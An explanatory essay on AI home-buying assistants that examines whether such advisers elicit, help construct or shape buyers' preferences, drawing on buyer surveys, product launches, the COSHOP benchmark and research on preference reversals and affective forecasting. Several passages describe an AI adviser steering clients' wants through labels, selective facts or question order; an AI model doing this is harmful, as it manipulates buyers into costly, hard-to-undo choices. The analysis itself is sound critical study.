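# Eliciting or shaping preferences: AI advice on homes and other purchases that are hard to undo

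## What is an AI adviser doing when it suggests a need the client never mentioned?

People looking for a home increasingly describe what they want to an AI system, either a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or an assistant on a property website. The system acts as an adviser, recommending houses and leaving the final choice to the client. Like a good estate agent, it can also raise things the client left out, sometimes based only on a passing remark. The suggestion may uncover something she already wanted, lead her to start forming a new view, or give her a want she would not otherwise have had, and these can look the same to an observer.

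Take a couple who ask for a three-bedroom house under $450,000, within 40 minutes of one workplace. Along the way they mention a toddler, and that they like their evenings out. The AI infers that they need a walkable street, meaning one with shops, a park and a few restaurants within easy reach on foot. Neither of them has said a word about walking. The AI's next sentence could be:

- a question: "Does it matter to you whether you can walk to shops and restaurants?"
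- a fact: "From most of the houses that fit your list, the nearest restaurant is a 20-minute drive."
- a prediction: "You would miss having shops nearby."
- a label: "You're walkable-neighbourhood people."

When making a purchase, a preference is a ranking of options. At $450,000, a house on a walkable street might lack the third bedroom or a garden. If the couple would accept that loss, they have a preference for walkability that can guide their choice, but if they like the idea of walking to dinner and would give up nothing for it, walkability is at most a tie-breaker.

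A client's stated preferences are what they say they want, whether or not anybody asked, such as the number of bedrooms, the price limit and the commute. Even these may only roughly reflect what the client needs. "Three bedrooms" could mean somewhere for a grandmother to sleep at Christmas, and a sofa bed in a study might do.

At this point, walkability is an unstated need, meaning something the adviser believes would matter to the clients although they have not mentioned it. This is only a guess and may be wrong, because a toddler and evenings out fit a fenced garden and a short drive into town about as well as they fit a walkable street. The adviser has some general grounds for bringing up the street, since the couple's list covers only the house and the commute. In Cotality's *AI in housing* (2026), a survey report from a property-data company, 72% of prospective buyers agreed that the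 right neighbourhood matters more than the perfect home. That gives the adviser a decent reason to ask this couple about neighbourhoods, but little basis for telling them which kind they like.

The effect of the adviser's question depends heavily on the couple's history. Suppose they spent five years in a flat above a bakery and left walking off their list only because they took it for granted. In that case, the question elicits a preference they already have, which can then guide their choice.

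Suppose instead that the clients have only ever lived where everybody drives, so they have no preference yet about walkability for the adviser to bring out. They might spend two Saturdays on foot in different parts of town, discover that they enjoy pushing a pram to the park but that the bars would keep the toddler awake, and work out what they would pay to live within walking distance of a park but away from bars. This is constructing, in which clients form a preference during the decision, from information, examples and questions.

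Or suppose the clients were content with driving, and would have stayed so if the AI hadn't told them what sort of people they are. A week later they reject every house on a cul-de-sac. The AI has changed what they prefer, which is shaping. Calling it shaping doesn't imply that the AI did something wrong, since an adviser can shape a client's wants by accident, and the client may be glad of it.

Constructing a preference and shaping one overlap. The fact about the 20-minute drive may be true, and a couple who weigh it are doing their own thinking. But the adviser chose that fact over others, perhaps over the equally true one that the houses near restaurants have smaller gardens, and the choice can tilt what the couple end up wanting. The adviser's wording doesn't reliably show which is happening either. The label could reach a couple who have always thought of themselves that way, in which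 case it elicits a preference, if clumsily, and an innocent question can plant an idea. The couple might reply "yes, that's us" in any of these cases, so the adviser can't tell from their agreement whether it has elicited, constructed or shaped a preference, and the couple may not know either.

The wording affects what the clients can check. They can look up a driving time the same evening, but they can test the prediction only by living in the house. The label contains no distance or price, and to reject it they have to dispute a description of themselves.

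### Why a home is a hard case

Most experience with using machines to guess what people want comes from recommender systems, software that selects and ranks films, songs or products for a user, usually from data on past behaviour. A person who streams films might choose a hundred a year. A bad suggestion wastes twenty minutes of her time, and the system records that she stopped watching. If she buys boots that pinch, she can return them.

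Home buyers get very little of this correction. Older baby boomers who sold had typically owned their homes for 15 years, according to the National Association of Realtors' *2026 Generational Trends Report*. At about that pace, a person buys a handful of homes in a lifetime, each for a different household at a different age, so what she learned from one purchase may not carry over to the next. Undoing a mistake means selling and moving again, at great expense. PYMNTS's *The AI House Hunter Meets a Skeptical Market* makes a similar point about AI tools, arguing that one misread calculation does compounding damage because a house can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and have financial consequences for 30 years.

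The adviser has no better chance to learn than the buyer does. It can log clicks, saved listings and tour requests, but all of these come before the buyer has lived in the house. Nobody observes how the couple would have fared in the house they turned down.

### How many buyers use AI, and how far they trust it

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 are relevant here, and most of their sponsors have something to sell to home buyers. Bank of America, a mortgage lender, published the *BofA Study* (2026). Realtor.com, a property website, published *82% of Americans Use AI for Housing Market Information, Realtor.com® Survey Finds* (2025) on the day it launched an AI search tool. Cotality sells property data, and its report recommends verified data. NerdWallet, a personal finance site paid by partner companies, ran the survey behind El Issa's *2026 Home Buyer Report*. Veterans United, another mortgage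 lender, sponsored a survey that BAM, a news site for estate agents, covered in June 2026. Han's *Consumers use AI in homebuying, agents shift to advisor role* (2026), written for the trade publication HousingWire, draws on several such surveys.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtor.com | 7–8 August 2025 | 1,000 US adults interested in buying or selling their main home, or who had done so within two years | 82% use AI for real estate information |
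| NerdWallet (El Issa) | November 2025 | Prospective US buyers | 48% will use AI |
| Cotality | 29 January–9 February 2026 | Recent and prospective buyers in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia; Cotality gives no sample size | 16% of prospective US buyers trust AI to help find a home, down from 30% in 2025 |
| Bank of America | 13 April–10 May 2026 | 2,000 US adults who own, have owned or plan to own a home | 20% used AI for homebuying research in the past year |
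| Veterans United (BAM) | Published by June 2026 | Prospective buyers | 53% are comfortable buying with no human involved |

Survey estimates of AI use range from a fifth to four fifths. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered and what the pollsters asked. Realtor.com surveyed only people who were in the market or had recently left it, and counted any use of AI for real estate insights. Its headline refers to "Americans", though the sample doesn't represent Americans in general. Bank of America included owners who may not have looked at a listing in ten years, and asked about research for a purchase. NerdWallet's 48% measures intended use. Still, a fourfold gap is large for differences in method to explain, and the true share of active buyers who consult AI remains uncertain.

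Bank of America found that, among prospective buyers who had used AI, 57% had used it to estimate costs or affordability, 55% to learn about the buying process, and 52% to research neighbourhoods, market trends or property values. So many of these buyers were discussing subjects where a remark about a toddler could turn into advice about a street. Use was higher among Gen Z, the youngest adult generation, at 32%. In *One in three Gen Zers is letting AI do their homebuying homework* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Graham Paterson, who runs the British AI property search engine Jitty, suggests that these buyers turn to AI because they do not know how buying a home works. Cotality's *75% of homebuyers expect AI in process* (2026) fits this explanation, since half of Gen Z respondents expected AI to make them more confident about buying, compared with 21% of baby boomers. If he is right, AI advisers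 most often guess at the needs of people who have little experience to check those guesses against.

The surveys seem to contradict each other on trust in AI because they measured different things. Realtor.com's respondents rated AI almost level with estate agents, at 61% against 62%, as a source that made them "smarter" about the market, but buyers can learn a lot from a source without letting it choose a house. Cotality's 16% comes from a chart that also shows the share of buyers who trust a person more for the same task, which for finding a home ranges from 52% to 65% across the generations. The 16% may well be the buyers who trust AI more than a person, which would exclude anyone who trusts both equally.

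The Veterans United result also needs careful interpretation, because buyers who could do without a human may still want one. A slim majority said they were comfortable buying without a human, but Bank of America found that 55% of prospective buyers prefer human expertise for touring homes and 54% for legal or contractual advice. In Han's figures, comfort also falls near the end of the process, with only 25% very comfortable closing a purchase alone.

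In Cotality's survey, 68% of buyers said they would manually verify all or a significant amount of what AI tells them, and 44% would pay extra for a human expert to do so. Checking is sensible protection against a wrong tax bill or a wrong date for the roof. It helps much less with an unstated need, because no public record shows whether the couple would miss the shops.

### What the tools do, and what their makers claim

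Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, put its listings inside ChatGPT on 6 October 2025 (Zillow, 2025). Users can ask for homes with a big back garden, for example, and see photographs, maps and prices in the conversation. To book a tour, find an agent or explore financing, they go back to Zillow, which has a commercial interest in those steps. Its rival Redfin added conversational search to its own website that November and later released a ChatGPT app.

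Homes.com, owned by the property-data company CoStar Group (2026), followed on 17 February 2026 with Homes AI, an assistant that takes requests by voice or text. In March, Zillow (2026) began a limited test on its own platform of an "AI mode" that remembers a user's preferences between sessions. On 2 June, Realtor.com released RealAssist, which runs on Google's Gemini model, to a small group of users. By August, it was extending the assistant to everyone (The Close, *Buyers Are Using Realtor.com AI for More Than Home Search*, 2026).

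RealAssist, whose features are the best documented, calculates monthly payments, compares neighbourhoods side by side, maps a morning route from school to office, shows how a street looks after dark, and keeps a buyer's budget and priorities between sessions, according to Realtor.com's *Realtor.com® Launches RealAssist™ AI* (2026). The Close relayed a July report from Realtor.com that 83% of interactions involve added context, financial calculations, neighbourhood assessments or questions about how a home would fit the buyer's life. Because that figure combines financial questions with lifestyle questions, it does not measure how often anything like the walkable street comes up. Lifestyle questions do appear among the real examples in BAM's *What Buyers Are Really Asking AI About Their Home Search*.

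The marketing goes well beyond the features. Realtor.com promises homes that "fit your life, not just your criteria", and an assistant that anticipates where a search is heading. Josh Weisberg, a senior vice president at Zillow, described AI mode as an experience that "understands what people need". In *Redfin puts forth AI chat tool for home searches*, an executive said Redfin was aiming for something like an agent "who knows what clients really want" after dozens of late-night conversations.

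In these companies' examples, though, the buyer usually says what they want. In Realtor.com's sample requests, buyers ask for natural light, a private retreat, no fixer-upper, or a condo closer to the trail. The assistant has to turn ordinary language into a search and remember the result. This is useful because a filter menu has no option for "private retreat", but the assistant is working with preferences the buyer has already stated.

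CoStar Group claimed more for Homes AI than the product could yet do. In February it announced that the assistant "continuously learns" users' preferences. Less than three weeks later, two of the people who built it told an Online Marketplaces reporter (*The New Industry Leader in AI Home Search?*, 2026) that they expected it to learn a buyer's tastes "in the near future". They also listed better memory, such as recalling that a buyer wants a garage, among the planned improvements. In the reporter's own trials, the assistant sometimes failed to follow a fairly simple request.

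Redfin's tool comes closest to the couple's case. Redfin says the tool asks follow-up questions about things like preferred commute time, which is a plain attempt to elicit preferences. The tool also suggests wider areas or looser filters when nothing matches, and testers said it showed them homes in neighbourhoods they had not considered. Seeing those homes may have helped some testers form a preference and pushed others into one. In early testing, people who used the conversational search viewed nearly twice as many listings as users of the standard search and were 47% more likely to request tours or other services. This may be because keen buyers are more likely to try a new tool. Even if the tool caused the whole difference, a tour request measures interest before the purchase, and no company reports in these announcements that it asked buyers after they had moved in whether the home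 suited them.

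## Do buyers know what they want before an adviser asks?

An adviser can elicit a preference only if the client already has one. Economists traditionally assumed that a person has a stable ranking of options, and that her choices, her ratings and the prices she names all reveal it. Since about 1970, psychologists have collected evidence that people often work out what they want while deciding, and that the way somebody asks affects their answer.

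### One person, two rankings

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets have almost the same average payoff. The safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. Someone with a settled ranking should choose the bet she would charge more to give up.

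In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Every time 127 of them (73%) had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because careless students would also have chosen the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet, and 83% never did. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

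Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. Because a price is in dollars, people start from the dollars they could win, $16 or $4, and adjust down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets, so the odds count for more. One student chose the safe bet all three times but priced the long shot higher each time. When Lichtenstein interviewed him after the session and asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah."

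The effect persisted when people played for real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the game in a Las Vegas casino for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). The 44 players who finished it included seven professional dealers and an estate broker. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the other one higher 81% of the time. Most games used five-cent chips, so the stakes were small compared with the price of a house. The effect was weaker in a version of the 1971 experiment in which people named a buying price, as house hunters do.

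None of these studies involved choosing a home, but if the effect carries over, a couple could rank two houses one way when an adviser asks which they would rather live in, and the opposite way when asked the most they would pay for each. Lichtenstein and Slovic guessed that a used-car buyer working out a counter-offer would give too much weight to the seller's asking price and too little to the car's condition and mileage.

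### How people build a preference

In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) turned findings like these into a general account of shopping. People can handle only so much information at once, so they often lack a well-defined preference and construct one, using whatever strategy suits the task. A couple comparing three houses might weigh the garden against the commute for each. With 60 listings, they are more likely to rule out everything above a price limit, and might miss a house they would have picked from a list of three. Bettman and colleagues grant that people have firm, stable preferences about some things.

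Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed query theory, which describes one way people could construct preferences. A person forms a preference by asking herself a series of questions. She gives the most and the richest answers to the first question, because her attention fades and her early answers interfere with later ones. The researchers meant the theory to explain why owners ask more for an object than buyers will pay. Owners think first of reasons to keep the object, while buyers think first of reasons to do without it. When experimenters made sellers start with the drawbacks, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

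An adviser's questions can set the same kind of order. Asking the couple "What would you enjoy about walking to dinner?" before "What would you give up for it?" may leave them keener on a walkable street than asking the same questions in reverse. Neither order is neutral, even though the questions contain nothing false. Any assistant that asks follow-up questions has to put them in some order, even if its designers never thought about it.

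### What people leave off the list

Even a buyer with steady preferences may fail to mention them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied this in three groups of business students facing or recalling a decision that mattered to them. The students first wrote down every objective they thought relevant. Then they read a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives without a match were the ones they had left out.

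| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives (average) | Left out (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA, weekend executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 |

All three groups omitted slightly more than half. The MBA students had already made their choice, so they might have been out of practice at thinking about it. The internship students did no better, even though they were still making their choice and had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people.

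The omitted objectives also mattered to the students. On a nine-point scale, the internship students rated the objectives they had left out at 6.8 on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed. Bond and colleagues added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9, so they were not giving everything high marks. When the executive students ranked their top ten objectives by email a week later, 35% put first an objective they had not originally written down. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at the disk-drive company Seagate about the aims of its new software business. Although each had time to revise their list afterwards, they named on average only 36% of the objectives that the group then agreed on.

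By this measure, the couple's original list probably covers less than half of what matters to them, which gives an adviser a good reason to suggest things they left out. It is weaker evidence that the missing items were already preferences. Students could tick an objective without saying what they would give up for it, and the design can't distinguish an objective that a student had forgotten from one that the list suggested to her. Bond and colleagues considered whether students ticked extra items to look thorough, and replied that the answers were anonymous and the ratings high. That addresses insincere ticks, but a student who had never thought about working with a diverse group of people could read the phrase, find it appealing, and sincerely give it a seven. Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

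### Questions, examples and explanations

If buyers need help to form some preferences, the kind of help should depend on what they are missing. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) presents a formal model of this called COPREF, short for co-constructed preferences. In its example, a novice is buying hiking boots, and asking her what lug depth she wants is pointless if she has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread.

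In the model, a product has a set of features, and at each turn *t* of the conversation the user has a preference state *S<sub>t</sub>*, the set of features on which she has formed an opinion so far. The state starts out small. A feature joins it when the adviser brings that feature up in a suitable way, and what counts as suitable depends on the feature's type. The types come from the economics of information, and they carry over to houses fairly easily:

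| Type of feature | What the client needs | What unlocks it | In a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing new | A question (an example or explanation also works) | Price limit, number of bedrooms, longest commute |
| Experience | To see or compare real options | Examples | An open-plan kitchen, tolerance for street noise |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | An explanation | Foundation type, flood-zone status, how a heat pump works |

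The same feature can be a search feature for one client and an experience feature for another. The couple who lived above a bakery already know how much they value walkability, so the adviser only needs to ask, but the couple who have always driven may need those Saturdays on foot before they can answer.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question about it or first ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everybody. This supports the idea that questions alone are not enough, but the researchers used a lenient measure of success. They counted a preference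 as unlocked if the participant typed anything into the box, and did not check whether she still held it the next day or would have paid for it.

It is also harder to give buyers useful examples of houses than of clothes. A photograph can show a neckline, but not how noisy a street is at a toddler's bedtime. Even a viewing lasts only half an hour, and buyers may misjudge what living there for years will be like.

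The same team built COSHOP, a benchmark to test current systems. In it, an AI agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then. The main score, team accuracy, is the share of conversations in which she picks the item she was after.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received a full list of preferences at the start, but team accuracy was 27.6% when it had to help the shopper develop them. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when a question could unlock every feature, and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested scored above 56% in any of the three product categories. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

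All five models asked many questions and showed many examples, but the median number of explanations was zero for each, even though their instructions summarized all three types. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly. The descriptions in the examples often gave little beyond the features the shopper had already asked for. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones, its team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. A property assistant with the same habits would keep asking buyers to confirm that they want three bedrooms instead of asking what kind of street they want to live on.

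The lack of explanations may matter less than it seems. COSHOP sorts features into types with a statistical rule based on each shopper's past purchases. For all 100 simulated readers, the rule classes a book's author as a credence feature, though hardly any real reader needs a technical explanation of an author's name. Credence features made up about a quarter of the relevant features for clothes and a tenth for films, so the lack of explanations would not account for most of the low film scores.

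A deeper problem is that the model's adviser can't influence which value of a feature a shopper prefers. Each simulated shopper has a fixed target item, *x\**, and her preferred value on any feature *f* is the target's value, *φ<sub>f</sub>(x\*)*. Suppose the target is a house five minutes' walk from the shops. Once the adviser has raised walkability in a suitable way, the shopper wants a five-minute walk, whether the adviser gave a balanced account, didn't mention that houses near the shops have smaller gardens, or told her that people like her love to walk. She also can't change her mind later, because a preference never leaves the state once it has joined.

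The adviser in COPREF can leave the client ignorant, and a misleading final report can lead her to pick the wrong item, but it cannot make her want the wrong thing. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people revise their preferences, and point out that their simplified shoppers should be easier to help. That is a fair defence if the aim is to measure whether an agent teaches its users enough. But a system that scored 100% on COSHOP could still be very good at instilling preferences that its clients would be better off without, because the benchmark cannot detect them.

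### The case for preferences that already exist

Despite its name, COPREF describes people discovering preferences that were fixed from the start. The economist Charles Plott held that real people are like this. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), everyone has coherent preferences, but people need practice and a reason to care before their choices reflect them. On this view, reversals like those in the gambling experiments are mistakes people make through inexperience.

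Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, describes two replies to Plott's hypothesis. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott treats rational choices as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain irrational ones. Sugden and his colleagues tested the hypothesis in experiments and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated practice with real money at stake. This counts against the strong form of Plott's claim, though practice may still reduce some errors.

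Even if the hypothesis is true, it is little comfort for housing, because buyers get so little practice. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online game in which 646 people spent a budget on imaginary fruits. Players started with a rough guess at each fruit's fixed value and learned the actual value by buying the fruit. They discovered most of the values and then largely stopped experimenting. Players with fewer rounds or less money left more fruits untried. The errors that remained tended to be underestimates, because players didn't buy the fruits they underrated and so never learned their actual value.

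This experiment assumed that preferences exist and studied how people discover them, so it can't settle whether real tastes work that way. If they do, a woman could buy three homes in her life and still wrongly believe she would hate living in town. An adviser that persuaded her to spend an afternoon there would be helping her discover a preference, even if she had told it she didn't want to live in town.

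Simonson (2008) makes a more moderate objection in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* He accepts that people construct some preferences, but thinks researchers have exaggerated how many. People find it hard to judge a feature in isolation or to trade one against another, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and some of the famous experiments made this worse by using unusual tasks. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which are stable dispositions that exist before anything tests them and matter most once a person experiences the product. His objection has some force for homes, because everyone has lived somewhere, while few people have ever needed to value a one-in-three chance of $16.

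Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, suggest that these dispositions are often broader than any product feature. A child who has never eaten chocolate can still have a taste for sweet things. In the same way, the couple might have no opinion on walkable streets and a strong, long-standing dislike of driving. Kivetz and colleagues point to a formula from earlier work by Amos Tversky and Simonson that combines the two sources of preference:

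*V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)*

Here *V* is how much a person values house *x* when she sees it among the set of options *S*. *v(x)* is the value she would give the house whatever else she was shown, *g(x, S)* is the part that depends on the other houses shown, and *θ* sets how much that part counts. If *θ* is zero, an adviser can't change which of two houses she prefers by changing the rest of the shortlist. If *θ* is large, showing her a dull house beside a mediocre one can make her value the mediocre one much more.

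An observer sees only the combined result of disposition and setting, and Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard to test which of the two produced a given choice. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that the notion of an inherent preference is unclear and that a preference can be both constructed and stable. Someone who builds the same preference from the same memories every time she is asked will look exactly like someone who had it stored.

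According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers take a middle position, that people construct their preferences when they are new to a type of product. This seems the most plausible view of house hunting too. First-time buyers are new to it, and a couple who have bought before are partly new to it again when they first look for a home with a toddler. Such buyers probably start with some firm dislikes and general tastes, and work out the rest as they search.

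### What remains of the contrast

Some clients, like the couple from above the bakery, already have a preference that an adviser can elicit. The evidence doesn't show that people make up all their preferences on the spot, which would mean that every adviser was shaping them. But when clients have never had to think about a feature, the adviser will affect their answer whatever it does, through the order of its questions or the houses on its shortlist. Saying nothing also has an effect, because it leaves clients with the half of their objectives that happened to come to mind.

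Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring constructed preferences to architecture, which builds something new. The older view treated measurement as archaeology, which uncovers what is already there. The paper proposes a "building code" for doing it well. On this view, an adviser can do a better or worse job of helping a client form a preference, even if the client had none beforehand.

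Eliciting and shaping then differ largely in degree, depending on how much the result depends on what the adviser happened to do. To test this, the couple could choose between two houses and also put a price on each. They could also think about the gardens before the restaurants, and then reverse the order. If they would give up the third bedroom for a walkable street however they are asked, the adviser has done little more than raise the subject. But if their answer changes with the order of the questions, the adviser is largely deciding for them, perhaps without meaning to.

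When a client's answers conflict, she may still be able to say which one she stands by. Kahneman argued this in emails to Sugden in 2015. He thought that people who see their inconsistent answers side by side can often tell which is closer to their "true self", but are sometimes dumbfounded. Sugden doubts that there is a true self to consult. The client's verdict is useful whoever is right, because by then she has considered the question both ways. If she is dumbfounded, she has no preference yet to elicit, and an adviser that tells her what she really wants is making it up.

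However, consistent answers do not prove that a preference existed before the adviser spoke. A couple whose adviser called them "walkable-neighbourhood people" might pass every one of these checks because they have come to accept the label. Ruling that out would require knowing what they would have wanted if the adviser had never said it.

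## How well do buyers predict which home will suit them?

A client who gives the same answer however an adviser asks the question can still be disappointed after buying the house she prefers. Her choice depends on a prediction of how she will feel living there, which psychologists call an affective forecast, and consistent answers don't show that the prediction is right.

People can usually tell whether a change will make them feel better or worse, but they are much less accurate about how strongly they will feel, according to Happier Lives Institute's research review *Affective forecasting* (2025). The most common error is to expect feelings to be stronger and last longer than they do, which Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* (2005) calls the impact bias. This makes it hard to choose a house, because nearly every choice between houses trades one good thing against another. A couple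 may know that they would enjoy a third bedroom and dislike a long drive, but to choose well they also need to know which feeling will be stronger.

### Students in dormitories, tenants who buy

The best-known housing study is Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert's *Location, Location, Location* (2003), about college students whose housing depended on a lottery. The students predicted, on a seven-point scale, how happy they would be a year later if the lottery put them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected a large difference, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy.

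The students had given physical features far more weight than social ones in their predictions, although social features mattered more for their happiness. Dunn later applied this finding to house hunters, advising them in UBC News' *The psychology of buying and selling a house* (2016) to consider how each place would affect their social relationships.

Because a lottery assigned the dormitories, students in good and bad ones should have been similar to begin with, which is rarely true of people in good and bad houses. But the method may exaggerate the students' error. When asked to predict their happiness in a dormitory, students would think about the dormitory, but when asked a year later how happy they were, they would also think about exams, friends and family. Dormitories on one campus also differ less than houses in different towns. The students weren't wrong to want the better building,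 since it cost them nothing extra, and an exaggerated forecast harms a client only when the client gives up something because of it.

House buyers give up a great deal. Odermatt and Stutzer (2022), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest Upon Biased Beliefs?*, used a German survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and in most years how satisfied they expect to be in five years. The main sample was 839 tenants who moved into a home they had bought, and who gave the purchase as their only main reason for moving. Odermatt and Stutzer calculated the error like this:

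*error = rise in predicted satisfaction − rise in actual satisfaction about five years later*

Both rises are measured against the same person's answers from four or more years before the purchase, so a buyer who is always too optimistic about the future isn't counted as mistaken about the house. The table shows predictions made in the four months before the move.

| Buyers | Number | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Error |
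|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 839 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Put more weight on income, success and possessions | 399 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Put more weight on family, friends and helping others | 282 | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.05 |

Buyers correctly predicted that they would be more satisfied after moving, but they underestimated how much the gain would fade. In the first four months after the move, their satisfaction was 0.42 points above its earlier level, and most of that gain faded within five years. Their average prediction error of 0.25 points is more than a third of the drop in satisfaction when the same people are unemployed.

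The result depends on who counts as a buyer. The larger error was found among people who moved in order to own. Among all 2,136 tenants who became owners for any reason, the error before the purchase was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tenants who moved to another rented home were also too optimistic after moving, by 0.10 to 0.15 points. The buyers' error concerns buying in general, so the study can't show whether they would have been happier in a different house.

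Overestimating a house is also different from regretting it, which means wishing you had chosen differently. On average, buyers in the main sample got less than they expected but were still slightly better off than before, so a buyer could be disappointed without having reason to regret the purchase. Wilson and Gilbert report that people work harder to make the best of a choice they can't undo, so other buyers may misjudge badly and never regret it. A buyer can also regret a sensible decision after interest rates rise or a noisy neighbour moves in. An adviser that learned only from clients' regrets would therefore have a poor idea of how well they had predicted.

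### The price of a long drive

Economists have a standard argument for not questioning a client's choice of commute. Nobody has to accept a long commute, so people who do must be getting something in return, such as higher pay or a cheaper house. If everyone chooses well, and jobs and homes are easy to change, people with long commutes should be as satisfied overall as people with short ones.

Stutzer and Frey (2008), in *Stress That Doesn't Pay*, tested this on the same German survey, using 39,141 answers from 19,088 workers between 1985 and 2003. They left income out of the calculation because higher pay is one way commuters could be compensated. Workers who travelled an hour each way scored 0.28 points lower on life satisfaction than similar workers with no commute. The commuters were no more satisfied with their homes and were less satisfied with their jobs.

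People who choose long commutes may differ from those who don't, which could bias the comparison in either direction. If they are the people who mind driving least, the comparison understates how bad the journey would be for everyone else. If restless people both live far from work and complain more, it overstates the harm. Stutzer and Frey therefore compared the same person across years with longer and shorter commutes, and the gap fell to 0.20 points. This removes the effect of stable traits, but not of events that affect both commuting and well-being. For example, someone who moves to be near a sick parent may get a longer drive and have a worse year at the same time.

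Some people may have been stuck with a commute they disliked, but Stutzer and Frey also found a gap among workers who had recently changed home or job and so had a chance to choose again. For an hour's commute, it was 0.12 points, about half the earlier figure. They suspect that people wrongly expect to get used to the journey. A better-paid job an hour away may also look like a better deal than it is. Perez-Truglia and Macedo Rubião (2026) argue in *Is Money Overrated?* that people overestimate how much satisfaction extra income will bring.

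Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. *The relationship between well-being and commuting revisited* (Dickerson, Hole and Munford, 2014) found no general link between longer commutes and lower well-being in British data. *Does Commuting Matter to Subjective Well-Being?* (Lorenz, 2018) found no general link with life satisfaction in the German survey's data from 2007 to 2013. An Australian study, *The effects of commuting and working from home arrangements on mental health* (2025), detected only a small harm, and only among men whose mental health was already poor.

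Studies of commutes that people did not choose find clearer harm. *The disutility of commuting?* (Jacob, Munford and colleagues, 2019) followed British workers who kept the same home and job while their journey time changed, for example because the firm moved. Longer journeys lowered women's well-being but not men's. In *Involuntary Changes in Commuting Distances* (Bettig and Lindlacher, 2025), life satisfaction fell by 3% on average among Germans whose employers moved further away, or about 0.2 points for someone who starts at 7. *Take It Easy!* (Kühne, 2025) also studied German firms that moved, and found a loss about two and a half times as large for employees without flexible working as for those with it.

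These forced changes are better evidence about driving itself, because the worker didn't pick the longer journey, but they tell us less about the couple, who would choose their drive and get a third bedroom in exchange. Commuters also differ in how much travel they want. Jacob and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 52% of respondents had a longer commute than they considered ideal, while 42% were within five minutes of their ideal. For most people, the ideal commute was longer than zero minutes.

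Even if Stutzer and Frey are right, the effect on the couple would be small. By their estimates, a worker who drives 40 minutes each way is about 0.06 points less satisfied than one with the average German commute of 22 minutes. Among people who had recently changed home or job, the difference is under 0.04. A third bedroom would have to add only a little satisfaction to make up for the longer commute.

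### Summer pools and old prices

Some errors come from the conditions in which a buyer makes up her mind. Projection bias is the tendency to assume that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they really will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave it a simple form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003):

*predicted value = (1 − α) u(x, s′) + α u(x, s)*

Here *u(x, s′)* is what feature *x* will be worth to the buyer in a future state *s′*, such as January, and *u(x, s)* is what it would be worth in her state today. *α* runs from 0, for a buyer who predicts perfectly, to 1, for a buyer who assumes she will always feel as she does now. Suppose a pool is worth $100 a week to her in July and nothing in January. If *α* is 0.3 and she views the house in July, she will predict that the pool will be worth $30 a week to her in January.

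In *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), Busse, Pope and colleagues used about four million American house purchases to test whether buyers give too much weight to conditions at the time of purchase. A swimming pool added more to the price of a house if it went under contract in summer rather than winter, and so did central air conditioning. A buyer will own the pool through every season, so the date of the contract should hardly matter. However, the difference for pools was less than 1% of the house price, and some of it may reflect that summer buyers can use the pool sooner.

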